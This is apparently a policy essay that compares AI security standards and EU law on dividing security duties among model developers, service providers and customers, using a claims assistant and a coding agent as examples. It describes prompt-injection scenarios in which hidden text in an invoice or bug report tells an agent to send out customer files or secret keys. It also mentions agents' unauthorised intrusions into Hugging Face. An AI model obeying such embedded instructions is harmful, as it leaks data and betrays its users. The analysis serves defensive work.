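| In the insurer's case | ETSI | AI Controls Matrix | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the language model | Developer | Model provider | Can be a provider |
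| Software firm that built and runs the assistant | Developer and system operator | Application provider; also orchestrated service provider if it runs its own platform, and model provider if it fine-tunes | Can be a provider, a deployer or both |
| Company that rents out the servers | No separate group | Cloud service provider | Usually neither |
| Insurer | Data custodian; also system operator if it installs the assistant itself | AI customer | Deployer |
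| Claims clerk | End-user | Part of the AI customer | Neither |
| Claimant | Affected entity | No role | Neither |

The software firm has the most roles. It is the system operator, and it is also a developer even if it never changes the model's weights, because ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts "an AI model and/or system" as a developer. ETSI adds that an operator can become a provider under the AI Act by changing a system, so a firm that considers itself only a reseller could take on a developer's duties without realizing it.

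ETSI has no separate category for customers. If the insurer buys the assistant as a hosted service, ETSI treats the insurer mainly as a data custodian and its employees as end-users. This leaves it unclear who makes some decisions, such as which clerks get access and which optional safeguards to switch on. The AI Controls Matrix handles this better by making the AI customer responsible for controls within its own organisation.

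Other duties have too many owners. Of the 49 "shall" provisions in ETSI's standard, 19 place the same requirement on both developers and system operators. This is harmless when each can do its own share, such as keeping an inventory of its own assets. It works less well for permissions, because the assistant has only one set and each company could assume the other had checked it. The two companies should write down which of them will check the permissions.

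Dividing the work by stage, with the developer finishing before the operator starts, wouldn't solve this, because 11 of the 15 families of controls in RAND's lifecycle guidance apply at every stage from design to operation. Access control, for example, matters in both the training environment and the insurer's office.

The Cloud Security Alliance requires companies to follow a Shared Security Responsibility Model (SSRM) and to tell customers which controls remain the customers' responsibility. But its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) also expand SSRM as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management", which is a different task. For example, an insurer can check thoroughly that a supplier is trustworthy without finding out which of them is supposed to keep the logs.

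### The claims assistant from design to disposal

**Design.** The insurer, as data custodian, decides which records the assistant may use and how sensitive they are, and tells the service provider. The provider then works out the assistant's permissions: read one policy, read the documents in one claim, write a note in that claim's file, and send a receipt to the address on record. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires the provider to grant only the permissions the assistant needs and to assess their risks. The model developer can't do this because it has never seen the database, but provision 5.1.3-2 requires it to tell the provider about threats it can't resolve, such as the model's tendency to follow instructions in documents. The provider uses this warning in its threat analysis and passes it on to the claims staff.

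**Development.** The model developer tests the model before release. The provider then re-runs evaluations under 5.2.3-3, since the developer is unlikely to have tested the model on repair invoices. The free scanning model may have no earlier results, so the provider has to write its own tests. It would be wise to test with made-up claims, because 5.2.1-4 requires everyone involved to protect sensitive test data.

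Fine-tuning adds further duties. *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, states that training data "SHALL avoid" personally identifiable information. Old claim files contain a lot of this information. M3AAWG also recommends giving a model's weights the same classification as the most sensitive data used to train it. A model fine-tuned on doctors' letters would then need the same protection as the letters.

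Provision 5.2.5-2 requires the operator to test the system before deployment, with the developer's support. A test of the model alone doesn't show what the finished product will do. The provider could connect the assistant to a copy of the mailbox and database, send it malicious invoices, and record all data that leaves the system. Under Provision 5.3.1-2, the provider also gives the claims staff guidance that covers the assistant's limitations and likely failures. A specific instruction such as "Never change a bank account because of a summary" would help a clerk more than a general warning about AI.

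The insurer needs to run its own tests. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that customers don't rely solely on their providers' audits, and to check whether assessments cover the customer's own configuration. The provider's tests wouldn't reveal, for example, that the insurer had given every clerk administrator rights.

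During maintenance, provision 5.4.2-1 requires the provider to log system and user actions. The insurer needs access to those logs to find out whose records left the system. CoSAI has the customer's governance staff decide whether an agent's session logs need a retention period, while the platform supplier provides the means to keep or delete them. M3AAWG requires the stored history of users' inputs to be encrypted and forbids logging passwords and keys. When the developer releases a new model, the provider evaluates it and, under provision 5.2.3-4, tells the clerks before switching to it.

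When the provider decommissions the assistant, provision 5.5.1-2 has it involve the insurer, as data custodian, and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The insurer cancels the assistant's keys to its database. The model developer may still hold old prompts that contain pieces of claims. The provision doesn't clearly cover those copies, because other customers still use the model and the developer hasn't decommissioned anything. The insurer and provider would have to deal with the copies in their contracts.

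### When a malicious invoice arrives

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to send ten other customers' files to an outside address. The table shows how each missed duty would contribute to the leak.

| Missed duty | Party | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about unresolved threats (5.1.3-2) | Model developer | The provider underestimates how easily a document can steer the model |
| Limit permissions (5.1.2-6) | Service provider | The assistant can open the ten files and email a stranger |
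| Re-run evaluations (5.2.3-3) | Service provider | Nobody notices that the latest model is easier to deceive |
| Test before deployment (5.2.5-2) | Service provider | Nobody notices that the assistant can combine database and email access to leak files |
| Match use to the data's sensitivity (5.1.2-5) | Insurer | The ten files include medical records the assistant never needed |
| Explain likely failures (5.3.1-2.1) | Service provider | The clerk approves an email to an unfamiliar address |
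| Log actions (5.4.2-1) | Service provider | The insurer can't tell which customers to warn |

The assistant's permissions matter most. If it could open only the current claim and send messages only to the address on record, the hidden instruction could still corrupt the claim's notes, but it couldn't reach the ten files. With broad permissions, the other precautions would only make the leak less likely or easier to investigate. For this attack, the companies that design and configure the product have more control over the damage than the company that trained the model.

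CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a prompt injection makes a chatbot expose personal information. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate, the application developer for guardrails, input checks and access to data, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and preparing its incident response. CoSAI leaves it to law and contracts to settle who compensates the customers.

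CoSAI's division of responsibility for prompts is less convincing. For a finished product bought as a service, it makes the customer accountable for what users enter and the application developer accountable for documents the system retrieves. The insurer would therefore be accountable for the malicious invoice if a clerk uploaded it, but the service provider would be accountable if the assistant fetched the same invoice from the mailbox. The clerk couldn't see the hidden text in either case, whereas the provider could scan both copies for it. It would make more sense for the provider to be responsible for checking all incoming documents.

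Such checks have their own limits. The same method doesn't work against both prompt injection and SQL injection, as David C explained in his comparison of the two attacks. Yet in its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, the Cloud Security Alliance advises validating uploaded content to prevent both. A provider that validated every invoice would still need to limit the assistant's permissions.

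### What the parties have to pass on

ETSI requires developers to disclose unresolved threats, provide hashes and announce security updates. It only recommends that they share test findings and design documents, which a provider needs to decide what to test. A model developer could therefore meet every requirement and still leave the provider to rediscover weaknesses the developer already knew about.

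The Cloud Security Alliance asks for more in its guidelines, which have the model provider prepare a Model Security Manifest containing a list of components, a description of the model and evidence of how well it resists attack. The application provider collects this and similar documents from its other suppliers, adds its own audit and penetration test results, and writes a single Application Assurance Report for the customer. The insurer then has one report to read instead of four. However, the company selling the assistant also chooses how to summarise the evidence about it, so the insurer should ask for the test results behind any claim it relies on.

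**Signed components.** The developer signs the weight file's hash with a secret key. The provider checks the signature with the matching public key, and uses a certificate from a recognised authority to check that the key belongs to the developer. M3AAWG wants every machine that runs the model to verify the signature on the weights. This is a good precaution, because an intruder might replace the file on one server after the provider has checked the original download. But M3AAWG requires only a hash for the weights and recommends a signature. It should require the signature too, because a provider can't verify one that the developer never made.

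A **bill of materials** is a list of a product's parts. For AI, the Cloud Security Alliance wants it to include data sources, models and outside services as well as software libraries and infrastructure, each with its version, source and licence. The application provider merges its suppliers' lists with its own, so the result covers everything from the clerk's screen to the underlying model. If a researcher finds a backdoor in version 2.1 of the free scanning model, a provider with an accurate list can find out within minutes which of its products use that version.

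A bill of materials doesn't show whether a part is safe, and it can go out of date. The Alliance requires a review at least once a year or after significant changes. That is too slow if a developer alters a hosted model without changing its version number, because the provider wouldn't know that anything had changed. The accuracy of a hosted model's bill of materials therefore depends on the supplier's notices of updates.

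ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. An outsider who finds wording that makes the assistant forward files can then tell the provider, which can restrict the email tool. The same wording may work on other products built on the model, so the model developer needs to know too. ETSI does not require operators to report such findings to developers, which is a serious omission because an operator will often be the first to encounter a new attack.

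The Alliance also wants model providers to notify customers promptly when someone steals or manipulates a model, and to supply evidence of how far the damage extends. It doesn't define "promptly" in hours or days. Given how long OpenAI took to notify Australia of the 2026 breach, an insurer has good reason to set a specific deadline in its contract.

The Alliance lists what a service agreement has to cover, including security requirements, changes to the service, logging, incidents, the right to audit and termination. It also advises the application provider to write a customer's requirements into its own contracts with suppliers. If the insurer demands notice of a breach within three days, the provider needs a shorter deadline from the model developer, or it will miss the insurer's deadline whenever the developer is slow to report a breach. An insurer has some bargaining power, but a small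 software firm buying access to a leading model probably has very little and may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

### What users can reasonably do

ETSI's standard mostly describes users as people to inform. ETSI says it created the end-user group because other parties had duties to inform and protect it. The exception is provision 5.2.1-4, which requires end-users, along with developers, operators and data custodians, to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. Its examples are training and test data, which a clerk rarely handles, but the wording is broad enough to cover a doctor's letter that a clerk is reading.

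Employers have to give staff AI security training suited to their roles, and to require all staff to keep up with the latest AI threats and vulnerabilities. The tailored training is worth having, but keeping up with the latest vulnerabilities is a job for the security team, since it would leave staff such as claims clerks little time for their own work. ETSI also recommends encouraging employees to report risks. CoSAI asks users to follow the organisation's policy, enter no more data than necessary, and report anything odd, none of which requires understanding how a model works.

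Consumers are end-users too, so a policyholder who chats to an insurer's bot gets the same explanations as the clerk. But nobody trains or monitors the policyholder, so the bot should be secure and safe to use even if she hasn't read the guidance.

ETSI requires training and CoSAI assigns responsibility for it, but neither cites a trial in which trained or warned staff let fewer attacks through. The insurer could run such a trial. It might divide 400 clerks into two equal groups, train one group, and later send every clerk a harmless test request to pay an account that doesn't match the file. If 10% of the untrained clerks and 20% of the trained ones would report the request, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, 80% of the trained clerks would have missed the request, which would be a strong reason to have the software compare account numbers instead.

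The insurer has more to do about AI tools that it never approved. If the official assistant is slow, a clerk might paste a doctor's letter into a chatbot on her personal account. The insurer would have no contract with the chatbot's owner and no log of what she sent, and the limits on the official assistant wouldn't apply.

CoSAI makes the organisation accountable for setting a policy, finding unapproved tools and monitoring their use. It suggests looking for network traffic to AI services and for AI subscriptions in departmental spending. These methods would catch a team that bought its own tool, but not a clerk who photographed the letter with her own phone. Oddly, CoSAI makes the AI service provider accountable for data governance in such tools and gives the organisation the lesser role of carrying it out. The provider can protect the letter once it arrives, but it can't know that the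 clerk had no right to send it.

A ban alone may only push the practice onto private phones. CoSAI also recommends criteria for turning a popular tool into an official system, based on how much people use it, how sensitive the data is and how much the business depends on it. If forty of the insurer's clerks are using the same chatbot to translate letters, they need a translation tool, and supplying one with a proper contract would probably protect more letters than reminding them of the policy again.

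### Models without a supplier

The division of duties assumes that the developer can be reached. The free scanning model may come from a student who uploaded the weights and then moved on to a job elsewhere. Such a developer can't notify operators of a security update without knowing who downloaded the model. ETSI's definition of a developer includes individuals and open-source models, but ETSI concedes that some provisions for developers are "less applicable" to them. Its standard offers little further help. A provision on checking data refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open source, but that clause contains none.

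In practice, the duties pass to whoever runs the model. CoSAI says that organisations hosting their own models have complete responsibility for security and must supply all the guardrails and monitoring. But elsewhere it holds the model provider accountable for built-in safety prompts, even when the model runs on the customer's own servers. That second rule is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download and alter.

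Running its own copy also helps the service provider, because the weights stay the same until the provider changes them and a silent update can't make its test results out of date. The provider should store an approved copy with its hash and have a replacement ready, since nobody else will supply a patch. The scanning model only has to turn images into text, so the provider can run it without a network connection or access to claim files. A backdoor could still falsify a figure on an invoice, but it would have no direct way to send data out.

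If the provider fine-tunes the abandoned model, it takes on a developer's duties. It then has to plan for security problems that it can't patch, including those it inherited. A provider that can't do this should use the model unchanged or choose a model that has a supplier.

### Firms too small to test

ETSI lets operators consider cost when they choose controls, and it recommends independent testers but doesn't require them. It doesn't, however, exempt small firms from testing. A provider with six employees has to re-run evaluations, test the finished product, keep logs and maintain an incident plan, just as a large one does.

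Some of the guidance would overwhelm such a firm. CoSAI's implementation plan lasts more than a year and includes a governance committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of its five layers. That committee would need everyone at this provider. One person could hold several posts, but then the committee would add little beyond a list of who does what, which the firm could write without a committee.

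A small firm can afford basic tests, since AgentDojo is cheap to run and the firm could add a few dozen invoices of its own. Testing against a skilled attacker who studies the product costs much more. The insurer is the larger company here and has the most to lose, so it could pay for that test and require the provider's cooperation in the contract. ETSI's duty would still fall on the provider.

A smaller customer, such as a two-person brokerage that buys the assistant, can't hire testers or judge an assurance report. But it can ask the provider for the insurer's test results, or start from the Cloud Security Alliance's free questionnaire for assessing suppliers. If the answers are poor, it can still use the assistant to summarise documents without connecting it to email or customer records. A provider that can't test its product properly should sell it with those connections off by default.

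## Whether one set of standards can replace many, and in time

A six-person provider has to decide which documents to follow before it tests anything. NIST, ETSI, the Cloud Security Alliance and CoSAI have all published requirements or advice that apply to its claims assistant, and they often ask for the same thing in different words. Some people want a single set of standards, so that a firm could certify its product once and show the result to every customer and regulator. Others think documents with different purposes should stay separate and be linked by mappings, which are tables that match requirements in one document to those in another.

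The main argument for a common set, made by Gekker and colleagues, is that without agreed standards every hospital, bank or government agency that deploys an AI system has to judge the system's security independently. The organisations repeat each other's work, and attackers can exploit whatever some of them miss. Reading several standards also costs money. ETSI's is free, but the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft European standard prEN 18282 at €149.80 or more.

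The argument for keeping separate standards is that those with similar titles can have different aims. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares two standards for managing AI within a company. ISO/IEC 42001, under which firms can already be certified, deals with risks to the organisation, while the draft European standard prEN 18286, written for the EU's AI Act, deals with risks to people outside it. If the claims assistant refused valid claims, the insurer might save money while its customers suffered. Certification under the first standard is therefore little evidence that a firm meets the second, and Nannini and colleagues doubt that an annex could close the gap.

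### One coding agent, three sets of standards

Suppose the provider also sells a coding agent in the EU, as a program that customers install on their own computers. A programmer describes a task, and the agent writes the code, runs tests and saves the changes in the company's repository. At least three sets of security standards are relevant to the agent.

The first set supports the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), an EU law on the security of hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The CRA covers the coding agent because customers install it, whereas a claims assistant that runs purely as a web service may fall outside the law. The European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI agreed in April 2025 to write 41 standards for the CRA. One sets out a general framework, 14 contain technical measures for any product, and 26 cover particular products such as browsers and routers.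 None of the 26 covers AI agents, and the group writing the browser standard agreed to exclude browsers with built-in agents.

The second is prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act. The third is ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on threats to AI systems.

| Standards | What they cover | Status | Gap for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 40000 series and related general standards for the CRA | Default settings, access control, encryption, handling of reported flaws | In preparation; 13 of the 14 general technical standards are due on 30 October 2027 | Prompt injection, data poisoning and misuse of the agent's tools |
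| prEN 18282 | Attacks specific to AI | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026; publication listed for 12 January 2027 | Conventional security; written mainly for "high-risk" systems |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks specific to AI, including prompt injection | Published on 14 October 2026 | No testable requirements and no legal effect under the AI Act |

The EN 40000 series is at an early stage. Its vocabulary, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, went out for comment with a listed publication date of 6 December 2026. The deadline for the general framework was 30 August. Most of the technical standards are due about six weeks before the CRA applies in full, which gives companies little time to use them.

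An outsider could file a bug report containing a hidden instruction to post the company's secret access keys in a public comment, and a coding agent that read the report could obey. An assessor using the general CRA standards would check who can log in, how the product stores passwords and whether the provider deals with reported flaws. The product could pass all of these checks, because the agent used permissions it was supposed to have.

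ISO/IEC 27090 would help the provider anticipate the attack. According to Nannini and colleagues, the final draft covers prompt injection and attackers who gain extra privileges through a chain of tools. But the standard, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), is meant to inform organisations, and the final draft had no "shall" requirements for an assessor to test.

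prEN 18282 comes closest to filling the gap. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the version sent out for comment, has separate sections on data poisoning, model poisoning, deceptive inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. It also has a clause on testing, with sections on what attackers know, red teaming and acceptance criteria. Threats related to generative AI, however, get a single section of less than two pages, with no such subdivision. That is little room for the kind of model most agents use.

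The standard may also not apply. The AI Act imposes most of its security requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German entry for the drafting project, confirms that prEN 18282 is mainly for suppliers of these systems. An ordinary coding agent probably isn't high-risk. The CRA would then legally require its provider to achieve an "appropriate level of cybersecurity". That requirement seems broad enough to include prompt injection, but the standards written for it wouldn't explain how to deal with prompt injection. The provider could follow prEN 18282 voluntarily, but wouldn't know how much this would count under the CRA.

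If a customer used the agent in a way that made it high-risk, for example as part of a safety system for critical infrastructure, both laws would apply. They already avoid some duplication. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI product that meets the CRA's essential requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the CRA's requirements cover them. In most cases, the procedure for checking compliance with the AI Act then covers both laws. For products the CRA classes as "important" or "critical", the CRA's own procedure can apply to the security requirements instead, so the provider may still need a separate assessment under each law.

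### Why the documents don't fit together yet

Different committees are writing the CRA standards and prEN 18282, on different timetables. Nannini and colleagues found no formal mechanism for coordinating this work and no published mapping between the two sets of requirements. They also found no published mapping between prEN 18282, ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI's baseline. A company that wants to use all three has to make its own, and no authority will confirm that it is right.

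ETSI's position depends partly on who was asked to write standards for the AI Act. Cadzow (2025), who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the baseline, said in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that ETSI had not been invited to write them. ETSI nevertheless mapped its work to the Act and reported that it matched most of the requirements. The mapping could help a company find gaps, but ETSI also wrote the baseline, and the mapping links the baseline to the law rather than to the other standards.

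Even careful authors make mistakes in such comparisons. Nannini and colleagues repeatedly link prEN 18282 to Article 15(4) of the AI Act, while the draft itself cites Article 15(5). Such an error is easy to fix, but a company relying on a mapping with hundreds of entries would need someone to check them first.

Technical content is easier to share than the documents that contain it. In October 2025, Meta published a rule for agents based on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the three conditions that let an attacker steal data through prompt injection. Less than four months later, in February 2026, Spain's data protection authority adopted a version of the rule in a 71-page guide to agents and data protection law, and neither organisation had to adopt the other's framework. Under this version, an agent needs human oversight if it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and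 takes actions that affect people, all at the same time.

The coding agent's provider could use the same evidence for several purposes too. For example, evidence that the agent can read public bug reports but can't open the file containing the access keys would be relevant to access control under the CRA, to prEN 18282 and to ETSI's rule on permissions. But one assessor might ask whether a stranger can log in as an administrator, and another whether the agent can do something that the programmer using it can't.

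### How long the documents take

| Document | First step | Later steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 (ETSI's baseline) | UK draft code, May 2024 | Technical specification, April 2025; European standard, December 2025 | 19 months |
| prEN 18282 | Project started, October 2024 | Draft for comment, May 2026; publication listed for January 2027 | 27 months if it keeps to that date |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Project started, 2022 | Draft for comment, April 2025; publication, October 2026 | At least 45 months |
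| NIST's overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | Outline for one overlay, January 2026; no public draft by early December | Almost 16 months so far |

The starting points differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison. ETSI began with a nearly finished UK text, and the work took 25 months counting from the November 2023 guidelines behind that text. NIST's concept paper was a plan for documents that NIST hadn't written. The first public text of prEN 18282 came 19 months after the project began, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that this step was more than eight months late.

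AI agents changed considerably in the meantime. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents appeared in December 2025, too late for the prEN 18282 drafts that Nannini and colleagues examined in January. Between July and October 2026, developers disclosed their agents' unauthorised actions at Hugging Face and elsewhere. The German consultation on prEN 18282 closed on 15 July, so experts could not use it to submit comments based on the later cases.

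ISO/IEC 27090 has taken even longer. *AI security standard 27090*, a specialist's blog post from ISO27001security, notes that work on the standard began in the year ChatGPT appeared. The post attributes ISO's slow procedures to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree on a worthwhile text.

That effort involves more than 1,000 experts, who contribute to the European committee on AI. A draft goes to national standards bodies in 34 countries and needs English, French and German versions. The draft on risk management alone attracted over 400 requests for reconsideration. At half an hour each, these would take the committee about 200 hours, or five full working weeks. Much of this time goes toward winning acceptance, because companies and governments are more likely to follow a standard they had a chance to change.

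To save time, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final vote on certain AI standards if the consultation result is positive, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The experts will address the comments in the next version, which they will start preparing immediately after publication. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary, and Nannini and colleagues say it applies to six of the most delayed drafts. If prEN 18282 is one of them, any complaints made in June that its section on generative AI is too short might not be addressed until the second edition.

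Other forms are faster but give up something different:

- **Technical specifications.** ETSI's baseline appeared in this form eight months before it became a European standard, but without a vote by national standards bodies it carried less weight.
- **Living documents.** OWASP can update its AI Exchange at any time, so a product could pass an audit in March and fail in April without having changed. An auditor needs a dated copy.
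- **Community lists.** OWASP's list for agents is short and had reviewers from NIST and the European Commission. It tells the provider of the coding agent which attacks to consider, but passing an audit against it gives no legal presumption of compliance.

Government agencies can also act quickly when they don't need wide agreement. NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices on incidents about three months after the disclosures began.

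A standard could have one part that changes slowly and another that changes quickly. The slow part would require the provider to test its agent against current attacks and to fix or report any weaknesses found. The fast part would be a separate list of those attacks, revised every few months, and each audit would record the date of the list it used. Writing the attacks into the standard itself would be a mistake. AgentDojo's attacks often worked in 2024, but GPT-5.5 later resisted them all, so a standard that had adopted that benchmark would have become much too easy to pass.

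### How experts ranked standards

Gekker and colleagues' study, published in July 2026, is useful here because the researchers asked experts to compare standards with other ways of improving AI security. More than 20 people took part. Five gave initial interviews, 14 attended a workshop and rated the importance of 68 possible projects, and seven estimated how much effort the projects would take. The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness:

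cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project therefore scores well if it is important, fairly easy and not already crowded. AI security standards came seventh in the published list for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance. They were eighth in the raw scores and moved up because the researchers merged some projects and put one that qualified for both lists, on assessing and auditing companies, only in the list for importance.

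Auditing scored 1.74 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 0.54 for standards, and ranked eighth for importance. The experts apparently saw more value in better ways of checking companies than in additional technical rules. A shared auditing method might therefore save firms much of the work that a single standard would.

The exact ranks shouldn't be given much weight, and they don't show that experts think standards are unimportant. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, but the researchers converted a 4 to 10 points and a 5 to 100. Standards averaged 32.5 points, while the project in tenth place averaged 35.2. If one of the 14 participants had given standards a 5 instead of a 4, their average would have risen by at least 6.4 points, enough for sixth place.

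Three of the authors, including Gekker, also have a financial interest in the results because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers. The paper acknowledges that more standards and auditing could increase demand for them, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the study. RAND, whose staff also took part, had independent reviewers check specifically for bias. That reduces the concern, though reviewers can't tell how a different workshop would have voted.

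The study's description of a good standard is more useful than the ranking. A good standard identifies the parts of an AI system that need protection, the threats to each part and the protection that would be adequate. It covers hardware, software and suppliers, because an attacker can bypass a strong defence in one area. It also includes a process for regular revision and sets requirements that an assessor can measure. Gekker and colleagues criticise phrases such as "adequately protect" the weights, and prefer requirements that specify encryption, access limits and how quickly monitoring should detect an attack. ETSI's "proportionate protections" for confidential weights would not be measurable enough by these criteria.

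These aims conflict. A requirement to detect an attack within a set number of seconds is easy to check, but the right number may differ between a coding agent and a hospital's diagnostic system, and it may be out of date in a year. Gekker and colleagues propose a table that plots security objectives, such as isolation and control of permissions, against components, such as models, data and hardware. Standards writers could use it to decide which controls belong where. It could also give mappings a common structure, since each requirement from the CRA, the AI Act or ETSI would have a place in it.

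### Testing a combined audit

Nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to settle this dispute. A mapping that looks complete on paper can still lead an auditor to overlook something, so someone should test one on real products.

Researchers could take ten products, including a coding agent, and plant known faults in each. One product might have write access it doesn't need, another might use an outdated software library, and a third might follow instructions hidden in bug reports. One group of auditors would examine each product once, using the mapping. Other groups would audit the same products separately against the CRA standards, prEN 18282 and ETSI's baseline. The researchers would compare the faults found, the hours spent and whether each regulator would accept the evidence.

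If the combined audit found as many faults in much less time, and regulators accepted it, small firms would have good reason to demand one audit even if the laws stayed separate. If it missed faults that the specialised audits caught, the mapping would be equating requirements that differ. Most likely, auditors could share evidence about permissions, components and updates but would need to assess harm to people outside the company separately. Even then, the six-person provider would no longer have to prove three times that its coding agent can't open the file with the access keys.

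## Whether the practices should be voluntary or required by law

A combined audit would save the six-person provider time, but in most countries no law requires the provider to have the claims assistant audited. More general laws still apply. For example, EU data protection law requires the insurer to keep doctors' letters secure, whatever software it uses. People disagree about whether governments should also require specific AI practices, such as testing for prompt injection or recording where training data came from.

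### Reasons to leave the practices voluntary

AI changes faster than legislators write laws. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was objecting to a federal proposal that would stop states from making certain rules for three years, but his point applies to any statute that stays unchanged for that long.

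The EU's AI Act doesn't define agents, and in early 2026 the Act's official help desk still called its views on them "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent's behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace, the agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, the law rules out all such agents, however well a provider secures them.

Legal duties also encourage superficial compliance. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Many published only cursory information or none, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A developer that wanted to trace poisoned documents would keep much better records than one that only wanted to comply.

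Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. If an audit cost €60,000 (an invented figure), the six-person provider would pay €10,000 per employee, while a company with 6,000 staff would pay €10. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade group, warned on the same panel as Fiefia that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. He was arguing for a single national standard, not against rules as such.

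His association's best-known figure is an estimate of federal savings, not of these costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the association expects overriding state AI laws to save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

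### Reasons to require them

Suppose one provider offers the insurer a claims assistant for €100,000 and another offers a better-tested one for €130,000. The insurer can't see the difference in security, so it buys the cheaper product. The careful provider loses the sale and has a reason to cut its testing. Benchmark scores help a little, but a low attack success rate may just mean that the testers used old attacks.

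Much of the harm also falls on people who had no say in the purchase. If the assistant leaks a doctor's letter, the patient suffers most, though she chose neither the provider nor its safeguards. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test it had no part in.

A developer that delays a release for extra security work may lose customers to one that doesn't. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, says competition is now so fierce that companies may release products they haven't tested enough. A legal duty to do that work would impose the same delay on both developers, at least if both sell in the EU.

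Banerjee and Aarne think the market works for some kinds of security. An outage loses customers immediately, so companies pay to keep their services running. But a secretly altered model may not drive customers away for months, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will lead companies to pay for the necessary defences. They still recommend voluntary NIST frameworks, along with research programmes and a centre where developers and security agencies can share information about threats. Voluntary frameworks are consistent with that doubt, because legislators can't usefully require a reliable test for tampering before someone has invented one.

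Supporters of legislation have good answers to objections about cost and speed. To limit costs, a law can exempt smaller developers. To keep up with technology, it can state a goal and leave the detail to technical standards. The answer on speed is weaker in practice, because the EU's standards are late and its goals are vague without them.

### What EU law requires

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Main security duty | Dates |
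|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resistance to AI-specific attacks | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Adequate protection of the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on | In force since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
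| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of hardware and software that connects to a device or network | Secure design, updates and reports of exploited flaws | Reporting from 11 September 2026; remaining duties from 11 December 2027 |

**Article 15** requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and deceptive inputs. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, though hidden text in an invoice could count as a deceptive input.

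These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The claims assistant probably falls outside Article 15. Nannini and colleagues treat a customer-service agent as high-risk if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions, but for insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, and a tool that summarises repair invoices does neither. The Act classifies systems by their use, but the damage from a prompt injection depends on the system's access to data and tools.

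**Article 55** covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test the models against attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties. The insurer and its provider don't take on these duties just by using such a model.

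"Adequate" protection is hard to define, so the EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Developers that haven't signed must show compliance another way.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory names the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include employees and non-state outsiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. The signatory must also cover any other attackers it expects, and it largely decides for itself whether those include a foreign intelligence service. The detailed measures include restricting access to unreleased weights and getting outside security reviews. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, since few attackers would then have reason to steal it.

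Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the provider must sell its coding agent without known exploitable flaws, give it secure default settings, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. If attackers start exploiting a flaw, the provider has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning, so even a firm with six employees will need somebody on call at weekends.

### The first months of enforcement

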